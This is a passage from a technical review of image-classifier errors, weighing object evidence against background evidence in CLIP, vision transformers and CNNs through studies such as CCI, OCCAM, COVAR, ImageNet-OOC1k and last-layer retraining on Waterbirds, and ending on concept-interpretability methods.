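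Let s be the cosine similarity between the image and the text for a class, and s_k the similarity with cluster k hidden. The weight of the cluster is its share of the total drop:

$$\Delta s_k = s - s_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

Suppose the photograph's similarity with "heron" is 0.30. Removing the bird lowers it to 0.22, removing the reeds lowers it to 0.28, and removing any other cluster leaves it unchanged. The drops are 0.08 and 0.02, so the bird gets a weight of 0.8 and the reeds get 0.2. Giving every patch the weight of its cluster produces a heatmap.

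There is reasonable evidence that these heatmaps find regions that matter. In one test, Agarwal and colleagues replaced pixels with noise, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest, and measured CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet at each step. Accuracy averaged about 18% across the steps with CCI and 25% with the next-best method, so CCI better identified the pixels CLIP needed.

To sort the errors, they made a heatmap for the class that CLIP had wrongly predicted and compared it with foreground and background masks from GroundedSAM, a tool that outlines whatever is named in a text prompt. They classed each error as foreground-driven or background-driven, depending on which mask the heatmap overlapped more. For foreground-driven errors, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the names of the predicted and true classes and asked whether the two look alike. If it answered "similar", they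 counted the error as fine-grained.

The analysis covered errors by OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, a model from 2021, on ImageNet and on CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs with usual and unusual backgrounds. Background-driven errors made up 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, while fine-grained errors made up 46.6% and 60.4%, respectively. In one typical fine-grained error, CLIP labelled a chimpanzee "siamang" (a kind of gibbon), and the heatmap covered the animal's face. In a background-driven error, CLIP answered "croquet ball", and the heatmap covered a grassy field.

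### Easy and hard animals

The CounterAnimals dataset is a good test of the two views because its name and design suggest that backgrounds make its hard images harder. It covers 45 ImageNet animal classes, each with an easy set, such as polar bears on snow, and a hard set, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background is an obvious possible explanation for the 14.5-point difference.

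According to the CCI analysis, background-driven errors made up 6.23% in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set. These must be shares of the errors, not of all images, because the corresponding figure for fine-grained errors, 60.4%, is higher than the total error rate in either set. The share of all images that CLIP got wrong because of the background is then

$$0.321 \times 0.0623 = 2.0\%, \qquad 0.466 \times 0.0726 = 3.4\%$$

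for the easy and hard sets. The difference is about 1.4 points, a tenth of the 14.5-point gap. On this count, the hard images are mostly hard for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues give flamingos as an example, since the birds' poses differ between the two sets.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested the same dataset with the backgrounds removed. Their procedure, OCCAM, uses a segmentation model to divide each image into objects. OCCAM then paints everything outside one object grey, crops the image to that object, enlarges it, and gives the result to CLIP. If the background had caused the whole gap between the easy and hard sets, removing it should have closed the gap.

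After masking, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. It stayed almost unchanged for two newer CLIP models, at around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on the DataComp dataset and 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on the DFN-5B dataset. Every CLIP model that Rubinstein and colleagues tested still had a gap of at least 5 points after masking. They concluded that the hard animals are simply harder to recognise, though backgrounds play some part.

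One possible objection is that OCCAM uses the true label to choose which object to keep. It keeps the one for which CLIP gives that label the highest probability. This probably raises accuracy on both sets, but it doesn't seem to have distorted the gap much. When Rubinstein and colleagues chose the object without the label, by how certain an ensemble of CLIP models was, the gap was 8.8 points instead of 8.5. They also report a gap of 15.2 points for AlphaCLIP with masks and 17.0 without, but this result is less informative because AlphaCLIP receives the mask as an extra channel and its input still includes the whole background.

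OCCAM and CCI both find that the background doesn't explain most of the gap, but their estimates of how much it explains differ considerably. In OCCAM, removing the background closed 6.5 of 15.0 points for one OpenAI model, or 43%. The CCI calculation gives about 10% for another. Some of the 43% may come from cropping, which makes distant animals larger as well as removing their surroundings. The two models also differ in size. Even so, the difference between 10% and 43% is large enough that CCI may be missing errors that the background helped to cause.

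OCCAM also found a much larger background effect on ImageNet-D, a dataset of generated pictures that place objects in stranger settings, such as plates in a swimming pool. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 17.6% of the pictures correctly with the background intact and 68.0% with it masked, or 60.4% when the object was chosen without using the label. Most of the objects were evidently recognisable. So backgrounds explain a minor part of the errors on CounterAnimals, which shows real animals in somewhat unusual places, but that finding doesn't apply to every picture.

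### How a background can tip the answer

There is good reason to think that CCI undercounts. It identifies the region that contributed most to the similarity with the predicted class. But, as in the diffusion classifier, the prediction depends only on differences between class scores, so a region can decide between two classes while contributing little to either score.

The heron in the car park shows how an error can count as foreground-driven even when removing the background would correct it. Suppose CLIP gives the photograph a similarity of 0.300 with "crane" and 0.295 with "heron", so it answers "crane". Hiding the bird lowers the "crane" score by 0.08, while hiding the car park lowers it by only 0.01 and leaves the "heron" score unchanged. The bird therefore gets 89% of the weight in the heatmap, and the error counts as foreground-driven. It also counts as fine-grained, since cranes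 and herons look alike. Yet with the car park hidden, "crane" would score 0.290 and "heron" 0.295, and CLIP would answer correctly.

An error like this has two causes. CLIP came close to answering "crane" because the birds look alike, but it wouldn't have given that answer without the car park. The background is most likely to change the answer in fine-grained errors, because similar classes often have close scores. The 60.4% may therefore include many errors that a different background would have prevented. A better test would be to hide the background clusters and see whether the predicted label changes.

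A result on Waterbirds points the same way. Agarwal and colleagues report that on images that CLIP misclassified, the mean background attention in their heatmaps was 0.16. If this is the share of the heatmap that lies on the background, the bird has most of the weight even on a dataset built so that the background misleads. (A rival method gave 0.04, so CCI is at least more sensitive than that.)

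The masks also lower the count of background-driven errors. The prompt for GroundedSAM was the class name followed by "foreground objects", so that the mask would include other prominent objects in the picture. Agarwal and colleagues describe an image in which CLIP responded to a bucket instead of the labelled object, and they class the error as foreground-driven. It should count as background-driven, because other objects are part of the background. On ImageNet, 44.3% of the errors were neither background-driven nor fine-grained, and an unknown share of these must involve an object other than the labelled one. The masks overlapped well with hand-made ones that cover only the labelled object, averaging 0.93 out of 1, so the extra objects add little to the mask in most pictures. However, pictures with a prominent second object are presumably over-represented among the errors.

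The results also depend on the layers at which the clusters are hidden. In the main paper, Agarwal and colleagues describe hiding them at every layer, but in the supplement they describe hiding them only at the last layer. By then, the patches on the heron may already contain information about the car park. Hiding the car park only at that point would leave some of its influence in place, and CCI would attribute that influence to the heron.

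### COVAR and the cost of editing

Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset, COVAR (short for controlled variants), in which they controlled the background. They started with 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used the image editor Emu2 to put every object on 20 backgrounds, including a desert and a living room, which gave 33,000 images. They then made further versions by changing the viewpoint or the object's size, and by flipping, rotating, cropping or shifting the picture.

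New backgrounds lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.78 points on average, to 52.2%. Accuracy barely fell for chimpanzees and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live by streams). Background-driven errors rose to 15.6% of all errors, but fine-grained errors were still far more common at 43.7%.

These numbers can be used to check CCI. Accuracy on the original photographs must have been about 76%, so the error rate roughly doubled, from 24.0% to 47.8%. If 9.1% of the original errors were background-driven, as on ImageNet generally, background-driven errors affected 2.2% of the images before the change. Afterwards they affected 7.5% (0.478 × 0.156). CCI therefore attributes only about 5.3 points of the 23.8-point loss to the background, although only the background was meant to change. Either CCI misses most of the background's effect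 here, or the editing damaged the objects.

Emu2 may have damaged the objects during editing, because it was told in words to leave them alone, whereas Malik and colleagues protected the object's pixels with a mask. In a survey, 41 people gave the edited images an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, which rules out gross damage. People might still overlook small changes in texture that affect a classifier, especially one that has to tell an alligator lizard from other lizards.

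Earlier experiments suggest roughly how large this effect is. When a generator repainted the original scene from a caption, ImageNet-trained networks lost 6.6 points in tests by Malik and colleagues, and OpenCLIP lost 3.0 in tests by Fathi and colleagues. A similar loss in COVAR would leave 17 to 21 points attributable to the new backgrounds, but this is only a guess, because those experiments used easier pictures and a gentler editing method. COVAR could provide a better estimate because it shows some classes on their normal backgrounds. If classifiers do as well on edited images of camels in the desert and polar bears in the snow as on the original photographs, the editing is harmless.

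The wrong answers suggest that the backgrounds had a real effect. For each background, Agarwal and colleagues listed the classes that CLIP predicted most often across all 33 kinds of object. On railway tracks, these included "bullet train" and "freight car". Neither class is in COVAR, so all of those answers were wrong, and damaged objects alone probably would not have led CLIP to predict trains. In the supplement, Agarwal and colleagues say that context often guides CLIP's predictions more than the object does. This is hard to reconcile with the main paper, which attributes only a small minority of errors to the background.

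The other changes in COVAR better support the view that the object is the problem. Showing the object from a new viewpoint halved accuracy again, from 52.2% to 26.1%, but the share of background-driven errors rose only from 15.6% to 16.8%. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy to 35.2%, and the share fell slightly. A classifier can evidently do badly for reasons that have little to do with the background, although an image generator also produced the new viewpoints and may have damaged the images.

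Agarwal and colleagues also shrank the object by extending the scene around the original photograph by up to eight times. If that factor refers to the width, the original photograph ends up 28 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, which is less than two patches for ViT-B/16. Accuracy fell to 25.0%, and background-driven errors rose to 33.9%, compared with 23.7% for fine-grained errors. Background-driven errors outnumbered fine-grained ones on the shrunken objects in 14 of the 18 CLIP-type models they tested, which contradicts their statement that fine-grained errors dominate throughout. The result makes sense because when the object is too small to recognise, most of the remaining evidence is scenery.

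### Errors that come from the class names

Some of CLIP's errors may come from an ambiguous class name rather than from the object or the background. For example, "crane" refers to both a bird and a machine.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for such failures inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites CLIP's final image vector as a sum of a few components chosen from a list of 30,000. Many of the components respond to a recognisable pattern. To estimate how much component j contributes to the similarity y between an image and a class name, they approximated the change in y from switching the component off:

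$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here a_j is the component's activation, and the derivative measures how strongly y responds to it. They first measured the usual contribution of each component in real images of a class, with its mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j. They then took images that did not belong to the class but still had a high similarity to its name, and computed

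$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A z-score above 3 marks a component that contributes far more than it usually does. For example, if a component adds 0.010 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004, and adds 0.025 in a picture of something else, its z-score is 3.75. The researchers inspected the flagged components by hand.

Researchers found more than 220 failure cases in CLIP ViT-B/16. Of these, 76 involved words with several meanings, and 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where a picture can match one part of the name without showing the named object. Another 21 came from writing in the image, and 57 from spurious correlations. Spurious correlations make up about a quarter of the cases, but this doesn't measure their share of CLIP's errors, because each case is a pattern that can affect a handful of images or many. The list also depends on the threshold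 and on what the researchers recognised.

These cases complicate the argument that most errors concern the object itself. If CLIP gives a construction crane a high score for the bird, the evidence for that score is on the labelled object, and a method like CCI would presumably classify the error as foreground-driven. But the machine doesn't look like the bird and may be easy to see. A clearer class name could fix the error without changing how CLIP processes images. Dreyer and colleagues found that fuller descriptions helped, particularly with errors caused by writing in the image, though less reliably with those caused by ambiguous words.

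They also compared CLIP's use of class names with the other common approach, training a linear classifier on its image vectors. The linear classifiers were less affected by ambiguous names but more affected by spurious correlations. In one example, they trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma in photographs of skin, using a CLIP model made for skin lesions. A reddish background made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma. When they changed the amount of red in the pictures, its accuracy on melanomas dropped from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The effect of the background on errors can therefore depend on the classifier's last step, even when the image encoder stays the same.

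## The case that errors come from competition between object and background evidence

On the competition view, misclassifying a heron in a car park is a typical error. The object and the background each provide evidence for various classes, and the prediction depends on how the model weighs that evidence.

In at least one case, the evidence from the object and the background is roughly additive. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that a network's class scores for a Waterbirds picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone.

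### Objects at increasing distances from their backgrounds

Bersch and colleagues built a dataset called ImageNet-OOC1k to control how strongly object and background disagree. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image-editing model and kept only the backgrounds that looked right. They also collected 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they pasted objects at random positions onto 260 of the backgrounds, producing 953,862 pictures.

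Each background keeps the class of the object that used to be in it. A scene that once contained a jacamar (a tropical bird) counts as a jacamar background, even if a teapot now sits there. The distance between object and background is the distance between their two classes, which Bersch and colleagues computed from classifier weights. If u_i is the weight vector for class i in a classifier's last layer, then

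$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

The distance between two classes is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so two bird classes with a cosine of 0.7 are 0.3 apart, and two classes with vectors at right angles are 1 apart. The researchers computed these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale, averaged them and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. For each background, they then ranked the classes from nearest to farthest.

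A simple model shows why accuracy might fall with distance. Suppose a picture's final vector is the sum of a units along the object's class vector and b units along the background's, where both class vectors have length 1. The score for the object's class is then

$$z_{\text{obj}} = a + b\,(1 - D)$$

With a = 5 and b = 3, the score is 7.1 at a distance of 0.3 and 5.0 at a distance of 1. If some other class scores 6 in both pictures, the network gets the first right and the second wrong. The object evidence is the same in both, but only the nearer background also supports the object's class. A falling curve would therefore fit the shortcut view as well as the competition view, since the network is losing a helpful cue.

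The curve did fall in all 35 models. Accuracy dropped by 9 to 19 points, 14.5 on average, between the nearest 25 classes and the farthest 25. Two control tests on six representative models showed that both object and background evidence matter. Replacing the background with black, white or random noise lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. With backgrounds alone, accuracy was 13.3%, and about a quarter of the wrong guesses were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

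For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy instead tended to rise with distance, and for 25 of these the rise was strong. Models recognised unrelated objects on these backgrounds better than related ones. These backgrounds were more often rooms, roads and other human settings, while the most harmful backgrounds were mostly nature scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes may create narrower expectations about what belongs in them, but they haven't tested this. The additive model above can't explain these exceptions, because it predicts a decline for any background that supports its own class.

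Pasting could have caused some of the decline. The researchers checked whether objects were smaller, nearer the edge or more distorted at greater distances, and found almost no relation. When they also allowed for some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others, the average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so roughly a third of it seems to come from harder cut-outs appearing at greater distances. Differences in brightness and colour along the pasted edge, measured on a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, explained almost none of the rest. The researchers couldn't rule out that distant pairs also look more wrong together, for instance because a fish lit from above by the sun doesn't match a lamplit living room.

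The result also depends on how distance is measured. When Bersch and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, accuracy first fell and then rose again as distance increased. They reproduced the decline, by 8.1 to 12.5 points, using distances from newly trained classifiers built on three image models that weren't used in the original measure. The decline seems to reflect how classifiers separate the ImageNet classes, which doesn't always match how a person would judge whether an object belongs in a scene.

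### Reading a class from each patch

These accuracy figures can't show whether a model that answers wrongly still held evidence for the object. To find out, Bersch and colleagues looked inside ViT-B/16 with a method from Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. The method compares each patch token with the class vectors, just as the network does with the final CLS token:

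$$p_i = E\,x_i$$

Here x_i is the vector of patch i, E is the matrix whose rows are the class vectors, and p_i is a list of scores, one for each class. The patch's prediction is the class with the highest score. Ordinary training doesn't require patch tokens to be readable in this way, because the network applies E only to the CLS token. Yet Vilas and colleagues found that in the last block (a block is one round of attention and further processing), 67% of ViT-B/16's patch predictions were correct. The share of images with at least one correct patch prediction was higher than the model's accuracy, so some misclassified images had a patch whose prediction was correct.

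These patches do not reliably show where the object is. In ViT-B/32, a version with larger patches, 71.9% of object patches predicted the object's class, and so did 56.2% of background patches. Blocking the exchange of information between patches reduced the overall share from 60.7% to 0.1%. A patch of grass can predict "cow" because it contains information from the cow's patches, or because the class vector for "cow" partly encodes grass. There is evidence for both explanations. With the object's patches removed from the input, 38.7% of background patches still predicted the missing object's class. With the background removed, the share among object patches dropped to 44.7%, so the background also helps object patches predict the class.

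Patches that name the object are therefore not independent witnesses. Fifty of them might all be repeating information from five.

### Found-but-lost errors

Bersch and colleagues applied the method to 75,000 of their composite pictures, spread evenly over the range of distances. For each patch p, they compared the class it named, ĉ_p, with the classes of the object and the background:

$$s_p = D(\hat{c}_p, c_{\text{bg}}) - D(\hat{c}_p, c_{\text{obj}})$$

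A positive value means that the class named for a patch is nearer to the object's class than to the background's. Suppose a teapot stands in the jacamar scene and the class named for a patch is "hummingbird", which is 0.2 from "jacamar" and 0.9 from "teapot". Then s_p is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so the patch counts as evidence for the background. Values within about 0.09 of zero count as undecided. The researchers then sorted the pictures into four outcomes.

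| Outcome | Final answer | Evidence in the 196 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean win | Right | At least 20 name the object's class, and over 75% of decided patches favour the object |
| Contested win | Right | Anything weaker |
| Found-but-lost | Wrong | At least 20 name the object's class |
| No detection | Wrong | Fewer than 20 name the object's class |

ViT-B/16 classified 57.2% of the pictures correctly. Found-but-lost errors occurred on 14.1% of all pictures and accounted for about a third of all errors. The rest were no-detection errors.

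In found-but-lost errors, the right class was among the top five answers 98.7% of the time and had a median rank of second, compared with 37% and ninth for no-detection errors. Over the last few blocks, the number of patches that indicated the object grew from about 2 to 142 in clean wins, but stopped at around 54 in found-but-lost errors. At the final stage, the patches moved further towards the object, but the CLS token moved away from it. The researchers call this a failure of aggregation, meaning that the model had the evidence but didn't combine it into the right answer.

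Some of that evidence may have appeared too late to affect the answer. The CLS token last takes in information from the patches during the attention step of the last block. As Vilas and colleagues point out, anything the last block adds to the patches after that step can't affect the answer. Bersch and colleagues sorted the outcomes by the state of the patches after the last block, so they could have counted a patch as identifying the object even if that information was added too late to reach the CLS token.

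Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. ViT-RelPos-B/16 has no CLS token and averages its final patch tokens instead, so every final patch contributes to its answer. Even so, 14.9% of its results were found-but-lost. In those cases, the other patches outweighed the object's patches in the average, which is a direct example of competition.

Found-but-lost errors don't explain most of the decline in accuracy, which is a bigger problem for the competition view. As object and background grew further apart, the frequency of these errors changed only modestly. Clean wins were replaced mainly by no-detection errors, in which few patches predicted the object. Competition could still have caused those errors if the background overwhelmed the object before its evidence spread, but the object might equally have been too small or unclear to recognise.

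The boundary between the two kinds of error is also somewhat arbitrary. The average cut-out covered about 10% of the picture, or 20 patches. An object half that size could have all its patches classified correctly and still count as undetected, unless its evidence spread to the background. The right class was in the top five in more than a third of the no-detection errors, so "no detection" is too strong a name for some of them.

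### Recovering lost answers

If the right answer is often in second place, a rule that knows when to prefer the runner-up should be able to recover it. Bersch and colleagues noticed that the patches supporting the right class tended to form a tight cluster, presumably on and around the object, while those supporting the wrong answer were scattered. They measured this for a class c as

$$\text{spread}(c) = \frac{1}{|P_c|} \sum_{p \in P_c} \| x_p - \bar{x}_c \|$$

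P_c is the set of patches assigned to class c, x_p is now the position of a patch on the 14 by 14 grid, and x̄_c is the centre of the set. The spread is the patches' average distance from that centre, in patch widths. It was measured in the second-to-last block, where the CLS token can still use the evidence.

The rule swaps the top two answers when the runner-up's spread is smaller by more than 1, its score is lower by less than 1, and the two classes are more than 0.5 apart. Suppose the model answers "lakeside" with a spread of 4.5, and "teapot" comes second with a spread of 2.0 and a score 0.6 lower. If the classes are 0.9 apart, the rule changes the answer to "teapot".

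On the 75,000 pictures, this corrected 4,277 of the found-but-lost errors (40.6%). It also corrected 428 other errors and made 456 correct predictions wrong. The net gain in accuracy was (4,277 + 428 − 456) / 75,000 = 5.7 percentage points.

Without the condition on class distance, the rule recovered 4,523 found-but-lost errors, only 246 more than with it. So in about 95% of the errors that the looser rule could recover, the wrong class was more than 0.5 away from the right one. Few of them can have been fine-grained errors, such as confusing a jaguar with a cheetah. The competition explanation therefore seems to apply to a different group of errors, at least on composite pictures.

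The 5.7-point gain probably overstates how well the rule would work on other pictures. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same pictures they used to measure the gain, and they present the rule as a diagnostic rather than a method for practical use. The rule also benefits from how the pictures were made. Every cut-out was at most half as wide and half as high as its background, so the more compact class will often be the pasted object. In an ordinary photograph of a dog that fills the frame, the more compact class might be the dog's collar, and the rule could then choose the collar over the dog.

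Without changing the thresholds, they tried the rule on four more transformers.

| Model | Accuracy before | Found-but-lost, share of errors | Net gain | Found-but-lost errors recovered per correct prediction broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 33% | 5.7 points | 9.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 11% | 0.9 points | 0.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 20% | 1.1 points | 2.3 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 17% | 1.9 points | 2.2 |
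| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 31% | 1.9 points | 1.9 |

ViT-B/16 is the most favourable case. In the smaller ViT-S/16, the rule made more correct predictions wrong than it corrected found-but-lost errors, and accuracy rose only because the rule also fixed other mistakes. ViT-RelPos-B/16 had nearly as large a share of found-but-lost errors as ViT-B/16, but its gain was only a third as large.

The swaps show that the right answer was recoverable but not why the model had lost it, and Bersch and colleagues say the cause is still unknown. Their internal evidence also covers only transformers. All the CNNs they tested lost accuracy with distance, but finding out whether a CNN finds an object and then loses it would take a different kind of analysis.

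### Retraining only the last layer

Older experiments on CNNs address the same question differently. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on four versions of Waterbirds and tested each network twice, once with the usual land and water backgrounds and once with plain grey ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately.

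| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In the third row, this training included no pictures of waterbirds on land. The network misclassified most pictures in its worst group, but it recognised the same kinds of bird almost perfectly once the background was removed. It therefore had evidence for the bird in the original pictures, but the background outweighed it.

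A shortcut learned from Waterbirds doesn't easily explain the last row, because that network trained on birds without any scenery. Its worst-group accuracy was still 20 points lower with backgrounds than without. It might have learned links between birds and scenery from ImageNet, or the unfamiliar clutter might have interfered with its features. Either way, a background can lower accuracy even when the final training set contains no link between background and label.

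If the evidence for the bird is present, changing how the network weighs it might be enough to correct the errors. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call deep feature reweighting. They train a network in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer and keep the earlier layers fixed. They then train a new last layer on a small set of pictures that the network hasn't trained on, with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on each background. The background doesn't predict the label in this set, so the new layer should learn to give it little weight.

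Suppose a network has only two features, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for "water" and −1 for "land". The original last layer computes 1 × bird + 2 × background. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Retraining the last layer might change the weights to 2 and 0.2. The same picture then scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the network classifies it as a waterbird, although neither feature has changed.

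On the standard version of Waterbirds, the procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs a background label for every training picture, reached 91.4%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, but this average gives most weight to pictures whose backgrounds match the bird, where relying on the background helps.

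Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then asked whether methods such as group DRO give a network better features or only a better last layer. Before the last layer was retrained, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for an ordinary network and 90.6% for one trained with group DRO. Afterward, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Retraining eliminated group DRO's advantage, so most of that advantage must have come from how the last layer weighed the features.

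They also found that a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet before it was given a new last layer already reached 88.2% on Waterbirds. ImageNet contains many birds, so the network had good bird features to begin with. The Waterbirds results therefore show that a misled network can hold evidence for the object, but they are much weaker evidence that a network will learn about the object from training pictures in which the background predicts the label.

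Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on pictures with an easy handwritten digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, both of which predicted the label. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on their worst group. A new last layer could still recover the harder image with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit matched in 99% of the pictures, the cars and trucks were recoverable too. A network can therefore fail to learn the object's evidence, but in these tests that required a perfect shortcut and a large difference in difficulty.

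### What a new last layer can't separate

Reweighting works only if the object and the background have separate features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reproduced the gain on Waterbirds, from 72.9% to 92.6%, and then tried the procedure on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones did.

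Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The overall average fell slightly. Some individual features responded only to the lesion, and others only to the coloured patch or to plain skin. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. The new last layer had kept some of these mixed features. In such a feature, the background has already displaced the object before the last layer weighs the features, so no choice of weights can undo that. The evidence consists of selected examples from one dataset, so it doesn't show how common mixed features are.

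*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) describes one possible remedy, in which the new layer can use features from every layer of the network. On skin-lesion images, this method selected most of its features from the deeper layers and very few from the early ones.

Some researchers reported gains from retraining even when the pictures for the new layer were as unbalanced as the original training set, which suggested that retraining itself helps. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, later tested this by varying the balance at both stages, from 5 rare pictures for every 100 common ones up to equal numbers. Retraining brought significant gains only when the second set was better balanced than the first, and a worse balance made the network less accurate on its worst group. They conclude that the earlier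 gains came mainly from hidden improvements in balance. For example, one earlier method gave extra weight to pictures that were hard for the first network to classify, and these tend to be the rare combinations.

This shows that a last layer trained on unbalanced pictures will go back to favouring the background, even when good object features are available. It doesn't contradict the finding that misled networks encode the object. The competition view and the shortcut view overlap here, because the weight a background carries against the object depends on how often the two appeared together in training.

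## What kinds of concepts CNNs and vision transformers learn, and how they are measured

A single feature in a network often responds to unrelated patterns, as in the skin-lesion network, so researchers usually look for concepts in combinations of features. They can train a direction on labelled examples, split activations into non-negative parts, or train a sparse autoencoder. All three methods find concepts for both objects and backgrounds, but telling the two apart requires comparing them with a segmentation mask. The larger studies below do not include that comparison.

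### Directions trained on labelled examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in which the researcher chooses the concept. To test for stripes, the researcher collects pictures of striped things (30 were enough in some experiments) and a set of random pictures. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network. The concept vector v_C is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped set.

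To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the researcher measures how the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

f(x) is the layer's activations for image x, and h computes the zebra score from them. If a step of 0.1 along v_C raises the score from 9.00 to 9.05, the sensitivity is about 0.5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity, so 90 out of 100 gives 0.9. The size of the effect doesn't count. A concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets a perfect 1.

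Even a set of unrelated pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In two widely used CNNs, the concepts that passed this test included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. If the mask for a dogsled covers only the sled, the husky is a background concept. TCAV can't show this because it treats the whole layer as one long vector and returns one number per image, with no information about position.

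A concept vector also captures whatever else the example pictures share. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, and the three top-ranked pictures showed pinstripes. If the example pictures for "stripes" showed striped animals on grassland, the vector might partly encode grass.

Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi published in 2018, does keep the position. It needs pictures with a mask for the concept, such as every patch of grass outlined by hand, and it learns a weight w_k for each of the network's feature maps so that their sum reproduces the mask:

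$$M(p) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\tilde{A}_k(p)\Big)$$

Ã_k(p) is 1 where feature map k is above a threshold at position p and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The output is a map of where the network encodes grass. The weights show which features encode grass, but not whether grass affects the score for "cow", so researchers have to measure importance separately.

### Splitting activations into parts

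Both of these methods find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, finds concepts without labelled examples. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, used its procedure on one class at a time. They took all the images that a network assigned to the class, rightly or wrongly, and cut them into evenly spaced crops. They enlarged each crop and ran it through the network, which gave one row of activations per crop. Stacking the rows gives a matrix A, which an algorithm approximates as a product of two smaller matrices:

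$$A \approx U\,W$$

Each row of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. The amounts in U can't be negative, so concepts can only add to one another, and they tend to be parts that people recognise. The researcher names a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. For pictures of blue jays, one concept might be the tail and another the sky.

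Kondapaneni and colleagues computed importance with integrated gradients. The usual form of this method raises all the concept amounts gradually from zero to their actual values and averages the effect on the class score along the way:

$$I_j = u_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial u_j}(\alpha u)\, d\alpha$$

u_j is the amount of concept j, and z is the class score. If only a linear layer follows, this reduces to u_j times the dot product of the concept with the class vector. Suppose a crop contains 2.0 of "tail" and 0.5 of "sky", and the dot products with the class vector for "jay" are 1.5 and 0.4. The tail then adds 3.0 to the score and the sky adds 0.2. Singla and Feizi's importance value is the same calculation for single features, averaged over images.

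### Sparse autoencoders

Factorising one class at a time gives a short list of concepts, ten per class in the work of Kondapaneni and colleagues. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Dreyer and colleagues used to find CLIP's failures, gives thousands of concepts for all classes together. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of three ViTs: an ImageNet classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions.

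The input is the vector x of a single token, and the autoencoder computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

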